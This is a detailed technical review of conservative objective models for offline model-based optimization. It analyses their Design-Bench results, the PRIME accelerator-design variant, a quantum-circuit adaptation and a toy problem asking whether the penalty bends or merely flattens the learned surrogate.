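The COM took 50 steps while the plain gradient ascent versions took 200, so they differed in more than the penalty. Plain gradient ascent can do well for a while before it collapses, so we can't tell from the best-of-128 scores how much of any difference came from the penalty and how much from stopping earlier.

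On TF Bind 8, COMs ranked sixth of ten, behind all three versions of plain gradient ascent. The task has only 65,536 possible sequences, and 128 picked at random have a 72% chance of including one from the top 1%. Because one success is enough, a method loses little by taking large risks with each sequence.

The methods differed even less on GFP, where eight of the ten scored 0.864 or 0.865 and only Bayesian optimization (0.254) and CMA-ES (0.054) failed. On UTR, all ten scored between 0.684 and 0.707. On Superconductor, COMs came eighth, ahead of only autofocused CbAS and Bayesian optimization.

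Trabucco and colleagues also compared gap thresholds using the true scores on Hopper and UTR, two of the four tasks on which COMs were among the best. They don't say whether those comparisons influenced the thresholds they chose. Because they used only two thresholds for all seven tasks, they could do little to favour a particular task.

### With fewer tests allowed

A team that can run only 20 experiments gains nothing from a good design ranked 90th. Trabucco and colleagues therefore reduced the number of proposals tested from 128 to 1 and plotted the best true score among them. On Hopper, the COM's best score hardly changed between 128 tests and 55. Plain gradient ascent needed about twice as many tests to reach its best score, which was lower than the COM's.

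If the COM's best controller were equally likely to be anywhere in the list of 128, 55 tests would include it only 43% of the time. The flat curve means that either several proposals were about equally good or the good ones tended to come early. This is evidence that the high Hopper score did not depend on one lucky design.

However, the comparison includes only the single-network version of gradient ascent, which scored 1.035 on Hopper, and leaves out the five-network versions, which scored 1.391 and 1.586. A typical proposal from the COM also isn't necessarily good, since its median Hopper design scored 0.375, well below the best visible design.

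### When a learned model supplies the score

Three of the seven tasks have no true measurement for new designs. The random forest scores the superconductor proposals, and neural networks score those for GFP and UTR. On held-out data, the rank correlation between the networks' scores and the measurements was 0.85 for GFP and 0.86 for UTR, slightly below the random forest's 0.92. But the held-out designs resemble the training data, while an optimizer searches for designs that don't.

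In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues defend the use of learned scoring models as a necessary compromise. These models train on more data than the competing methods see, including the better designs hidden from those methods, so they should be more reliable just outside the visible data. But a scoring model trained on overlapping data can share a surrogate's mistakes, and if both networks overrate the same unusual protein, the benchmark counts it as a success.

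On the UTR task, the scoring network's predictions differed so much from the measurements that Trabucco and colleagues replaced the measured scores in the dataset with those predictions. This made the task consistent, but the methods were then learning to predict the network's output instead of measured biology. The 2021 paper describes the scorer as a convolutional network with a correlation of 0.86, while *Design-Bench* describes it as a transformer with a correlation of 0.64, yet both report the same UTR scores for every method.

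COMs' lead did not come from these flaws. On the three tasks with learned scorers, COMs averaged 0.667, slightly below plain gradient ascent at 0.692 and CbAS at 0.687. On the four tasks with a simulator or a complete table of measurements, COMs averaged 1.224, compared with 0.977 for the mean of five networks.

The learned scorers may have understated the COM's advantage. Plain gradient ascent had the top Superconductor score, but the random forest that scored the designs can't predict a value below the lowest in its training data, so strange formulas may have scored better than they would in a laboratory. Nobody has made the designs from gradient ascent, so we don't know whether they are better superconductors.

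### The 2022 results

*Design-Bench* gives COM scores for its eight tasks, including TF Bind 10, ChEMBL and NAS, which were not in the 2021 comparison. The scores on the four continuous tasks are identical to the 2021 ones.

| Task | COM | Best other method | COM's rank of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.973 | gradient ascent, mean of five: 0.986 | 4 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.730 | CMA-ES: 0.670 | 1 |
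| ChEMBL | 0.633 | gradient ascent, lowest of five: 0.653 | 3 |
| NAS | 0.459 | Bayesian optimization: 1.079 | 6 |
| Superconductor | 0.439 | gradient ascent, one network: 0.518 | 8 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.944 | CMA-ES: 1.214 | 2 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.949 | MINs: 0.945 | 1 |
| Hopper Controller | 2.056 | gradient ascent, mean of five: 1.586 | 1 |

COMs had the best average rank, 3.25, ahead of 4.6 for gradient ascent on the lowest of five networks' predictions. They also had the highest average score over the eight tasks, 0.898, against 0.767 for gradient ascent on the mean of the five. Without the Hopper task, Bayesian optimization would have the highest average score, 0.749, and COMs would have 0.732.

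The weakest new result for COMs was on NAS, the task of designing an image classifier. The best visible network classified 63.8% of test images correctly. The COM's best proposals averaged 64.0%, while those from Bayesian optimization averaged 70.4%. All three ordinary gradient ascent versions scored exactly 63.77% in every trial, which suggests that the search kept returning the same design. Following gradients may work poorly when a design is a list of discrete choices.

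Some of these scores are doubtful, because the tables in *Design-Bench* conflict. The main table has normalized scores and the appendix has raw ones. Normalizing can't change the order of the methods, but COMs are first on TF Bind 10 in the normalized table and ninth in the raw one, where they scored 0.649 and CMA-ES scored 0.811. On TF Bind 8, COMs have 0.973 in one table and the older 0.945 in the other, although raw and normalized scores are the same on this task.

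With the raw scores for both TF Bind tasks, the COM's average rank would drop to 4.5, tying it with gradient ascent on the lowest of five predictions. The ChEMBL column has worse problems. The COM's raw score is 391,828, while no other method exceeds 46,682, and the normalized scores rank the methods in a different order. The clearest evidence for COMs in 2022 therefore still comes from the 2021 robot task results, which were reused without independent replication.

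The two papers also describe the robot datasets slightly differently. In the 2021 paper, the methods received the worst 40% of the Ant and D'Kitty designs (10,004 of 25,009), whereas *Design-Bench* says the benchmark removes the top 40%. Both papers report the same best visible scores and the same results for every method, so one description is probably a mistake.

### Later criticism and newer methods

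By 2025 the benchmark itself had come under criticism. A review by Kim and colleagues said that the TF Bind search spaces are so constrained that even simple gradient ascent does impressively, so a better method is hard to recognize. It also warned that an optimizer can exploit the learned scorer in the Superconductor task. Without the two TF Bind tasks and Superconductor, the COM would lose two of its weaker results and its doubtful first place on TF Bind 10.

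In their review, they also point out that most studies, including the one on COMs, report only how good the designs are. They recommend also measuring diversity (how different the proposals are from one another) and novelty (how far they are from the data). Measuring novelty would expose a method that only returns known designs. Kim and colleagues add that results on the existing benchmarks don't show whether a gain comes from a better surrogate, a better search or chance. The 2021 comparison has this problem because the COM and the gradient ascent baselines differed in both training and number of steps.

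Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale either. *Design-Bench* divides by the score range of the full dataset, while the formula in the review uses the range of the offline dataset. If the offline dataset means only the designs available to the method, the same TF Bind 8 result scores 0.945 on the *Design-Bench* scale and about 2.15 on the review's, because the best available sequence scores 0.439 on the *Design-Bench* scale.

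Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, report state-of-the-art results on Design-Bench with a newer method called SPADE. A COM predicts a single score for each design, with no measure of uncertainty. SPADE's surrogate is a diffusion model that produces a range of plausible scores, so the search can prefer designs whose score is both high and fairly certain.

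SPADE also has a penalty, which compares a design's average predicted score with the average measured score of its nearest neighbours in the dataset. The penalty applies when the prediction exceeds the neighbours' average by more than a small margin that depends on how far away those neighbours are. This limits each prediction separately, whereas the COM constraint limits an average. But in the published procedure, training computes the penalty only at designs from the dataset, while a COM also lowers predictions where the search would go.

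Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, criticize earlier work for emphasizing predicted values and instead train the surrogate to match the slopes of the true score. Slopes are hard to estimate from few data points, so their method, OptBias, first learns from artificial functions that resemble the real one near the data, then adjusts the surrogate to the real measurements. They report significantly better designs than the baselines when the dataset is small.

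### The same constraint on a quantum circuit

The COM constraint can be applied to any surrogate that gradient ascent can climb, not just a neural network. *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Sotirov, Paine and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a quantum circuit. The design's numbers set some of the circuit's rotation angles, training adjusts the others, and the prediction is the average result of a measurement at the end. An earlier method, quantum extremal learning (QEL), trains such a circuit to fit the data and then runs gradient ascent on it. COM-QEL adds the COM constraint on the gap, with its threshold τ.

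COM-QEL finds the inputs it penalizes by taking a single ascent step of the usual size, 0.05√d, while a standard COM takes 50 steps. Sotirov and colleagues compared COM-QEL with QEL and a classical COM on three artificial functions, using many random datasets for each.

| Function | Numbers per design | Qubits | Data points | Random datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two cosine waves | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
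| Ackley function, with many small peaks | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Rosenbrock function plus Ackley | 3 | 6 | 30 | 50 |

They measured usefulness, on a scale where 1 equals the best design in the dataset, and novelty, the squared distance to the nearest data point. They plotted the distributions but gave no table of scores. On the cosine function, COM-QEL found better solutions than QEL and avoided very poor ones, but its solutions were closer to the data on average. The usefulness of its solutions changed little between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1. On the Ackley function, COM-QEL again avoided very poor designs, but its designs were less novel than those of the other methods.

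In the Ackley test, Sotirov and colleagues also tried each half of the penalty alone. One variant only lowered predictions at the penalized inputs, and another only raised them at the data points. They conclude that the method needs both to improve usefulness while keeping enough novelty. This is one of the few direct tests of the second average in the COM loss, although it covers only a one-dimensional function.

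The third function splits into two independent parts. For this function, a circuit that linked only qubits within the same part did better than a general circuit on both measures. The classical COM moved farther from the data and matched that circuit's best usefulness, but it sometimes returned extremely poor designs.

The classical COM also did badly on the cosine function, where most of its solutions were worse than the worst from either quantum method. This is weak evidence about COMs as used on Design-Bench, because the researchers matched the models in size by giving the classical network only as many weights as the circuit had adjustable angles. For the cosine function that is about 48 weights, enough for a single layer of roughly a dozen units, while the standard COM has two layers of 2,048 units.

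The results across the range of τ also need careful interpretation. A single step from a random point raises the true cosine function by about 0.8 on average. If the scores keep their original scale, a perfect surrogate would satisfy the constraint at τ = 1 and violate it at τ = 0.1. The smaller thresholds therefore force the circuit to be flatter than the function it is learning, while the largest restricts the circuit only if it rises more steeply than that function. Similar usefulness at both settings could mean that the method is robust, or that the constraint had little effect on these small problems. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real quantum device.

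## How was the idea used to design hardware accelerators?

Soon after the COM paper appeared, researchers at Google and Berkeley, including Kumar and Levine from the COM team, adapted the method to design hardware accelerators, in this case chips specialized for running neural networks. *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021) introduced their version, PRIME. Companies usually design an accelerator by testing thousands of configurations in a slow simulator, and they start again when the target networks change. PRIME instead learns from the simulation results of earlier projects.

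### The design task

A design is a list of ten settings. They are the number of processing elements (small calculating units) in each of two directions, the memory per element, the number of cores, the memory per core, the number of compute lanes, the sizes of three specialized memories, and the bandwidth to main memory. Each setting has between 4 and 11 allowed values, so the number of possible designs is

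10 · 10 · 7 · 7 · 11 · 10 · 4 · 5 · 7 · 6 = 452,760,000

The true score is latency, the time in milliseconds that the chip needs to run a given neural network. Lower is better, so the search minimizes the predicted latency, and the dangerous errors are predictions that are too low. The chip must also stay under an area limit, which was 29 mm² when the researchers designed for one application at a time.

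The researchers used nine applications. MobileNetEdge, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 classify images; M4, M5 and M6 are Google's proprietary object detectors; U-Net divides an image into regions; and t-RNN Enc and t-RNN Dec are two parts of a speech recognition system. For each application, the researchers gave PRIME at most 8,000 feasible designs with known latencies, about one in 57,000 possible designs. They kept only the slowest designs they had sampled, so that there would be faster ones left to find.

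Most accelerator configurations are infeasible. Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar (2022), in *Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, attribute this to errors in building the designs in silicon and to failures in compiling the application or mapping it onto the chip. In the dataset the team later released, Google Research's *[PRIME, ICLR 2022] Colab Parsing Dataset* (2022), 78% of about seven million entries are infeasible.

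### The PRIME loss

PRIME trains its surrogate to minimize

E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] − α · E_μ[f̂(x)] − β · E_inf[f̂(x)]

Here y is the measured latency, E_D averages over the feasible training designs, E_μ averages over the penalized inputs, and E_inf averages over known infeasible designs. Because of the minus signs, training raises the predicted latency of the last two groups, and the weights α and β set how strongly.

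PRIME's first change to the COM method is how it finds the inputs to penalize. A COM uses gradient ascent, which changes a design continuously, but an accelerator can have 64 or 128 cores and nothing in between. Real latency can also jump when a setting changes. *DiffAxE* (2025), a later accelerator design method, criticizes gradient-based approaches in general because the relation between hardware settings and performance is highly discontinuous.

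PRIME instead uses a firefly search, an evolutionary method that keeps a population of designs. In the standard version, each design xᵢ moves towards any other design xⱼ that the surrogate rates better:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + b · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + random noise

The pull b weakens with distance, so designs tend to gather around several good regions instead of one. The search needs only the surrogate's predictions, not its gradients. During training, PRIME uses this search to find designs with suspiciously low predicted latency and raises their predictions. After training, it uses the same kind of search to pick the final design. As in a COM, the penalty therefore applies to the kind of design that the final search would choose.

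PRIME also leaves out the second average of the COM penalty, which holds predictions in place at data points. This resembles the one-sided objective of conservative Q-learning. If the network has an output bias, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to that bias to zero gives

E_D[f̂(x)] = E_D[y] + (α + β)/2

The surrogate thus overestimates latency even on its own training data. In the toy problem, the COM bound failed because the average prediction at data points had to equal the average measurement. Dropping the second average removes that constraint but doesn't improve the search. With α = 1, dropping it changes the line from 0.25x to 0.25x − 1. The average prediction at the penalized inputs falls from 0.125 to −0.875, below the average true score of −0.17. The slope is still 0.25, so gradient ascent still ends at x = 1.5, where the true score is −0.5.

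### Learning from designs that failed

An ordinary surrogate learns nothing from the 78% of configurations that are infeasible, because they have no latency to fit. A search on it can therefore easily end at one of them. PRIME's third term uses these configurations as examples of what to avoid.

This term adds information that the search penalty lacks. When PRIME penalizes a design found by the firefly search, nobody knows whether the design is bad. An infeasible design has already failed. The toy problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an earlier team had tried to build x = 2 and failed, and that training lowers the prediction there with weight β, using the COM's version of the squared error. The slope of the line becomes

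w = 1 − 3β

and turns negative when β is above 1/3. The search penalty could never turn the line downward, because its penalized inputs move back towards the data as the line flattens. The failed design stays at x = 2, so the pressure on the slope remains, and the search from x = 1 eventually turns back.

If β, the weight on the infeasible term, is too large, the surrogate's predictions can be too pessimistic for good designs that differ from a failed one in only one setting.

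### Choosing the weights without new simulations

A COM adjusts α automatically to meet a fixed gap threshold, whereas PRIME chooses α and β by validation. For each run, the researchers hold out the fastest 20% of the training designs and train on the rest. They then compute Kendall's rank correlation on the held-out designs. It compares every pair of designs and equals

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

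They keep the α, β and stage of training with the highest rank correlation. Comparing rankings makes more sense here than measuring prediction error, since the penalties push all the predictions up. Holding out the best designs also mimics the real problem, because the surrogate has to rank designs that are better than any it has trained on.

This validation tests only a short extrapolation, though, because the held-out designs still come from the slow part of the sample, while the final search looks for designs about twice as fast. In the toy problem, every line with a positive slope ranks x = −1, 0 and 1 correctly, so the rank correlation is 1 at every α and can't be used to choose among them. Kumar and Geng (2021) write in *Designs from data* that validation on the best designs "seems to perform reasonably well in practice" for methods inspired by COMs. They also call better validation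 strategies one of the most important open problems in the field.

### Results on single applications

The researchers compared PRIME with two online methods, Bayesian optimization and an evolutionary search, which could query the simulator while searching. The table gives latencies in milliseconds. The last column gives the lowest latency among the feasible designs that Google Research released, which shows roughly how much improvement was possible.

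| Application | PRIME | Better of two online searches | Best training design | Fastest released design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetEdge | 298.50 | 319.00 | 354.13 | 252.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 207.43 | 238.58 | 410.83 | 191.35 |
| MobileNetV3 | 454.30 | 501.27 | 938.41 | 405.19 |
| M4 | 370.45 | 383.58 | 779.98 | 335.59 |
| M5 | 208.21 | 198.86 | 449.38 | 202.55 |
| M6 | 131.46 | 120.49 | 369.85 | 127.79 |
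| U-Net | 740.27 | 791.64 | 1,333.18 | 610.96 |
| t-RNN Dec | 132.88 | 770.93 | 890.22 | 128.05 |
| t-RNN Enc | 130.67 | 865.07 | 584.70 | 127.97 |

Although PRIME saw only slow designs in training, its own designs were on average (geometric mean) 2.46 times as fast as the best training design and 1.54 times as fast as those from the evolutionary search. They beat the best training design on all nine applications and both online methods on seven. They also came within 2% to 21% of the fastest released design, but Google Research doesn't say whether all the released designs meet the 29 mm² limit.

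PRIME's lead over online search comes mostly from the two speech models, where the online searches did very badly. Without those two, its average advantage falls from a factor of 1.54 to 1.04. On t-RNN Enc, for example, the online searches ended at 865 ms, while the average feasible design in the released data takes 731 ms and even the deliberately poor training set contained one at 585 ms.

PRIME also needed 93% less simulation time than online search. That figure excludes the time spent simulating the logged designs, which is reasonable for a company with years of old simulations. A team without a log would have to create one first. At the failure rate in the released data, it would need to try about 36,000 random configurations to get 8,000 feasible ones.

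Yazdanbakhsh and Kumar also compared PRIME with the EdgeTPU, Google's existing accelerator for small devices, with chip area limited to 27 mm². PRIME's designs were 2.69 times as fast on average and used about two-thirds of the area. On the three MobileNets, the type of network that engineers had optimized the EdgeTPU to run, PRIME's designs were 1.85 times as fast. However, PRIME designed a separate chip for each application, while the EdgeTPU has to run them all.

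All of these latencies are simulated, including the EdgeTPU's, which come from a simulator that engineers tuned to match the real chip. Neither the PRIME paper nor Google's later account of the project reports a manufactured PRIME design.

### Several applications at once, and new ones

A company usually wants one chip that runs many networks, so the researchers gave the surrogate a second input, a short description of the application that included features such as its number of convolutional layers and total number of parameters. A single surrogate could then learn from the data of all applications. Its designs for several applications at once were 1.20 times as fast on average as those from online search, and finding them took 99% less simulation time. The saving is larger than for a single application because online search must start over for each new set of applications, while the surrogate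 can be reused.

In the largest of these tests, one chip had to run all nine applications within 100 mm². PRIME's design had an average latency 1.35 times lower than the online design. It had 64 cores instead of 128, but twice the memory per processing element (2 MiB instead of 1 MiB). PRIME's design was faster on six of the applications, and the extra memory made the speech models much faster. It was slower on M5, M6 and U-Net because it had less computing power.

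The team also asked PRIME to design for applications that were missing from its training data. On average, its designs were 1.26 times as fast as those from online search, which could simulate the new applications. When the surrogate had trained on two or four other applications, the two methods' designs were within about 1% of each other in speed. When it had trained on seven and had to design for U-Net and t-RNN Dec, its best design was 1.4 times as fast under the 29 mm² limit and 1.7 times as fast under the 100 mm² limit. The researchers link the growing margin to the number of training applications, but an easier comparison may also have contributed. The last test included t-RNN Dec, on which online search had already failed when it was the only application, and the training set included the other speech model.

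PRIME also worked on two other accelerator styles, NVDLA and ShiDianNao, with three applications each. Their design spaces contain up to about 2.5 × 10¹¹⁴ possible designs. PRIME's designs were 3.75 times better than the best design in the training data and 1.06 times better than those from the best online method.

### How much did the penalties contribute?

These comparisons test PRIME as a whole. To find out what the penalties did, the researchers removed parts of the loss and repeated the search. M4 gives the clearest case for them:

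| Source of the M4 design | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, no penalties | 1,139.76 |
| Average feasible design in the released data | 794.33 |
| Best training design | 779.98 |
| PRIME without infeasible designs | 432.78 |
| Better of two online searches | 383.58 |
| PRIME | 370.45 |

The ordinary surrogate led the search to a design 46% slower than the best one in its training data, and slower than the average feasible design. Conservative training was meant to prevent this failure. With the penalties, the search found a design three times as fast as the ordinary surrogate's. Both runs used a firefly search and the same kind of training data, so the penalties probably explain the difference.

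For M4, validation selected β = 0, so the infeasible designs had no effect on the surrogate and the whole improvement came from the search penalty. With β = 0, PRIME has the same loss as the version without infeasible designs, yet PRIME reached 370.45 ms and the other version 432.78 ms. This 17% difference must have another cause, such as a different α or random start, and it matters because 432.78 ms is worse than online search's result. Other runs with one weight set to zero also did not exactly match their counterparts.

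On both speech models, however, the ordinary surrogate already beat online search by a factor of more than five. PRIME's largest wins, which account for most of its average lead, therefore didn't need the penalty. They came from training a model on the whole log, in which designs with larger memories were visibly better for speech, and using that model to search for designs.

The validation procedure also often turned off the search penalty, setting α = 0 for two of the nine single applications and four of the six runs on NVDLA and ShiDianNao. In those six cases, the surrogate was either ordinary or penalized only on infeasible designs. This could mean some design problems don't need the search penalty, perhaps because the surrogate extrapolates well or because the infeasible designs already show which regions to avoid. It could also mean the rank correlation failed to detect a benefit, since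 it measures the order only among designs in the log. Running the same six cases with a positive α and comparing the simulated latencies would help distinguish these explanations. The paper also plots predicted against actual latency, which checks the surrogate more directly than the speed of one final design does.

On the three tasks where PRIME was compared with COMs, its designs were on average 1.17 times better. PRIME differs from a COM in its search, its use of infeasible designs, its lack of the second average and its way of choosing α, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped. The advantage is also about the size of the unexplained difference between the two M4 runs, so on three tasks it is weak evidence that PRIME is better at all.

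### Later accelerator research

Accelerator designers do not seem to have widely adopted the penalty. *Beacon* (2026), which designs accelerators from several smaller chips of different types, reviews the methods that train a surrogate on offline samples. It names Mind Mappings, GANDSE, VAESA and AIRCHITECT, none of which is a conservative model. They use ordinary differentiable surrogates, generative models or networks that predict a good configuration directly. *Beacon* also objects that these methods need many samples, which are hard to get when each evaluation is resource-intensive. The same objection would apply to PRIME's 8,000 feasible designs.

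More recent projects have mostly tried to generate good designs instead of correcting a surrogate's errors. *AIRCHITECT v2* (2025) describes a transformer that learns to predict good designs from examples. On applications it had not seen, its designs performed 1.7 times better than those of competing methods. DiffAxE uses a diffusion model to generate designs for a target performance, choosing from roughly 10¹⁷ possibilities. Its designs come within about 5.5% of the target, and its developers tested it on 600 neural networks. Such work has returned to the generative models that Trabucco and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

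Some projects have also relaxed the offline condition. *DiffuSE* (2025) guides a diffusion model with a predictor, starting from 10,000 random configurations, of which only 1,000 have measured results. It then evaluates up to 256 new designs and uses the results to improve the model. These results can correct a predictor that is too optimistic about some region, which reduces the need for a penalty. DiffuSE's measurements come from software that synthesizes and lays out each chip in a 7-nanometre process, so these designs are also simulated.

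PRIME's data may prove more useful to other researchers than its loss function. Kim and colleagues list accelerator design among the benchmark tasks for offline model-based optimization, with the simulator providing the true score. The released files contain between 500,000 and a million designs per application, at most 0.22% of the possible ones. Researchers without the simulator could train a surrogate on these files, but they could look up a proposed design's true latency only if the files included that design.

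## Does the penalty stop true scores from collapsing, or only flatten the surrogate?

The accelerator and robot results show that a search on a penalized surrogate can end at much better designs than a search on an ordinary one, but they don't show why. The penalty may bend the surrogate so that it stops rising in the directions where the true score collapses, and the search stops before it reaches bad designs. Or it may flatten the surrogate everywhere, so each step is shorter and the search ends before it has gone far. The difference matters because taking fewer steps on an ordinary surrogate would have the same effect as flattening, without the fifty extra gradient computations that a COM needs for every training update.

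### What bending and flattening predict

| | Bending | Flattening |
|---|---|---|
| True score along the ascent path | stays level however long the search runs | rises and falls as on an ordinary surrogate, but later |
| Distance moved | depends on the direction, and is short where the data run out | short in every direction |
| Order of candidates | designs in the collapsed region lose their lead | same order as on an ordinary surrogate, with smaller differences |
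| Ordinary surrogate stopped early | does worse, because different starting designs need different stopping points | does as well, at the right number of steps |

A short search can't distinguish the two, because a true score that stays level for fifty steps is consistent with both. An extension of the toy problem shows that a network can also do some of each.

### The toy problem with a surrogate that can bend

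The toy surrogate has so far been a straight line, which can flatten but not bend. We now give it two straight pieces that meet at x = 1, with slope w on the left and slope s on the right. The measurements at x = −1, 0 and 1 determine the left piece, which has w = 1 without a penalty. They don't constrain s, so we also start it at 1, which makes the initial surrogate the same as the ordinary line.

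With w = 1, forty ascent steps take the three data points to 1, 1 + s and 1 + 2s. These end points are on average a distance s beyond the bend, so the penalty lowers the right slope, s, at a rate of αs. With the straight line, the squared error counteracted the penalty because a flatter line fitted the data worse. Here no measurement lies beyond 1, so the squared error doesn't depend on s, and s falls to zero for any positive α. The ascents then stop at x = 1, and the penalty no longer lowers the slope.

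The penalty also flattens the left piece, because the ascents from −1 and 0 climb it. The ascent from −1 gains 2w², the one from 0 gains w before it reaches the bend, and the one from 1 gains nothing. With the threshold τ = 0.5, training settles where

gap = (2w² + w)/3 = 0.5, which gives w ≈ 0.65

A search from the best data point, x = 1, stays there and returns a true score of 1. Under the same threshold, the penalized straight line led the search to x = 2 and a true score of −2. The bend prevents the collapse, but the search doesn't improve on the best data point. If the true score kept rising beyond x = 1, the search would miss the better designs at x = 2 and x = 3.

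Taking no steps on the ordinary line would also return x = 1. The two approaches differ when the search starts from several designs, as it does in the benchmark. The table gives the true score at the end of each search.

| Starting design | Bent surrogate, 40 steps | Ordinary, 0 steps | Ordinary, 5 steps | Ordinary, 20 steps | Ordinary, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 |
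| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −2 | −5 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| Best | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary line, the search should ideally take forty steps from −1, twenty from 0 and none from 1. No single number of steps for all three starting points gives a median score above 0.25, while the bent surrogate gives a median of 1. This difference mostly disappears when only the best of the three scores is compared, because one lucky starting point is enough for a high score.

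If a real network instead met the constraint with a small peak at each data point, every search would stay where it started, and the median would be 0.

### How far the constraint lets the search move

Whatever shape the network takes, the gap threshold limits how far the ascents travel. Each step moves a design by η‖∇f̂‖ and raises the prediction by about η‖∇f̂‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an ascent of T small steps that raises the prediction by R can't move the design farther than √(TηR). The constraint keeps the average rise at or below τ, so over all data points

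average distance moved ≤ √(Tητ)

This limit is √(40 · 0.05 · 0.5) = 1 on the penalized straight line, which is exactly how far each design moved. The published settings for the benchmark's continuous tasks (T = 50, η = 0.05√d and τ = 0.5) give the limits below. The last column assumes normalized, independent coordinates.

| Task | Numbers per design | Limit on average distance | Typical distance between two designs |
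|---|---|---|---|
| D'Kitty Morphology | 56 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Ant Morphology | 60 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 | 9.5 | 101 |

On the two robot body tasks, the average ascent covers less than a third of the distance between two typical designs, and on Hopper less than a tenth. On these tasks, the constraint therefore has some of the same effect as flattening the surrogate. The discrete tasks use larger steps and a looser threshold, so the limit on distance has little effect there. For TF Bind 8, the limit is about 31, while two designs are typically about 7 apart.

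The limit applies to the average over all data points, so the 128 best designs, where the final search starts, could move farther than the rest. Moving only a short distance is also fine if better designs lie nearby. Kim and colleagues' review describes staying close to well-understood regions as the usual strategy of offline methods, because they cannot take new measurements to correct a mistake. The COM paper does not report how far its designs moved, but on the cosine function, the penalized quantum circuit of Sotirov and colleagues did keep its designs closer to the data.

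### True scores along the ascent path

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Trabucco and colleagues computed the true score after every ascent step, on two tasks, for a COM and an ordinary surrogate. The method does not use these scores. The ordinary surrogate's true scores were high at a "hand-tuned" number of steps but soon fell as the search continued. The COM's true scores stayed high, which supports the researchers' conclusion that a COM is much less sensitive to the number of steps.

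This is a real practical advantage, because a team with only a fixed dataset can't see where the ordinary search peaks.

The level curves are weaker evidence for bending, though, because they show the best true score among a batch of designs at each step. One design that keeps a high score can hold the curve level while the others collapse. In the toy problem, the best score on the ordinary line is 1 at zero, twenty and forty steps, while the median falls from 0 to −2.

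Flattening the surrogate can also keep the true-score curve level if the search ends soon enough. If a COM only slowed the search, as the penalty does with the straight line, its curve would look like the ordinary surrogate's stretched over more steps, and it would eventually fall too.

On Ant, the best of 128 COM designs scored 0.944 and the best visible design scored 0.565, so the COM search must have moved. Slower movement could still explain the result, since an ordinary search might also pass through such good designs early and leave them by its 200th step.

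### Why was a looser constraint more stable?

Trabucco and colleagues also varied the gap threshold τ on the Hopper and UTR tasks and plotted the same kind of curve. Within the range they tried, a larger τ gave more stable true scores.

One would expect the opposite, because a larger τ weakens the penalty. If the penalty prevents collapse by bending the surrogate, weakening it should allow more collapse, as it does in the toy problem. With w = 1, the gap is 1 + s², so a threshold of 1.25 allows a right slope of 0.5, and a search from x = 1 can reach x = 2, where the true score is −2. At τ = 2, the ordinary line already satisfies the constraint, and the search can reach x = 3.

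Flattening doesn't explain the result either. The tightest threshold should then give the most level curve, because the search would hardly move.

The trend must reverse at some point, because a very large τ never takes effect. That leaves an ordinary surrogate, and the researchers' plots show true scores falling on ordinary surrogates. Most of the thresholds they tried must therefore have been tighter than the most stable one.

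The paper doesn't explain the trend, but a tight constraint might make the surrogate jagged. Suppose the penalty leaves a peak at a data point, and near the peak the prediction falls off as ½k times the squared distance. Each ascent step then multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − ηk. If ηk is greater than 2, the search overshoots by more each time and moves away from the peak. On Hopper, η is about 3.6, so this happens when k is above 0.56. A peak with k = 0.56 drops by only 0.28 standard deviations of the score at a distance of 1, while two typical designs are about 100 apart. A looser constraint would leave gentler peaks that the search could settle on. The published curves don't test this explanation, but they suggest that a stronger penalty can itself cause instability.

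### The typical design

The best of the 128 proposals can score well even when a typical one does not, so the table compares the 2021 paper's median scores for COMs and for gradient ascent on one ordinary network.

| Task | Best visible design | COM, median | Ordinary gradient ascent, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.609 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.476 |
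| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.509 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.092 |

The penalty made a large difference on the three robot tasks. On Ant, the median design from the ordinary search scored less than a quarter as much as the best visible design, while the median COM design scored only 0.046 below it. Searches that used five ordinary networks instead of one still had medians below 0.19 on Ant. Over all seven tasks, COMs had the highest average median, 0.590, compared with 0.574 for model inversion networks and 0.464 for the single ordinary network.

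On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, however, the ordinary search's median was well above the best visible design, and the COM's median was lower. On Superconductor, the random forest that supplies the scores may score strange formulas too highly. On five of the six tasks in the table, the COM's median is within 0.06 of the best visible score. The penalty seems to pull the typical design's score towards that level, whether an ordinary search would have done much worse or somewhat better. This matches the toy example, where the bent surrogate avoided the collapse but brought no improvement.

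A search that stayed where it started would give similar medians on Ant and D'Kitty. The benchmark hides the better designs on these tasks, so the 128 best visible ones rank just below the cutoff and probably have almost the same score. If a search returned them unchanged, its medians would be close to 0.565 on Ant and 0.884 on D'Kitty. Bayesian optimization had medians of 0.567 and 0.883, so its typical proposal probably stayed close to the best visible designs.

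The best COM designs scored 0.944 on Ant and 0.949 on D'Kitty, so the designs did move from their starting points. But at least half of the Ant designs scored 0.519 or less, so if they started near 0.565, most probably became slightly worse. A few large gains and many small losses would be a good result for a team that can test 128 designs, but a team that can build only one might do as well with the best design it already has.

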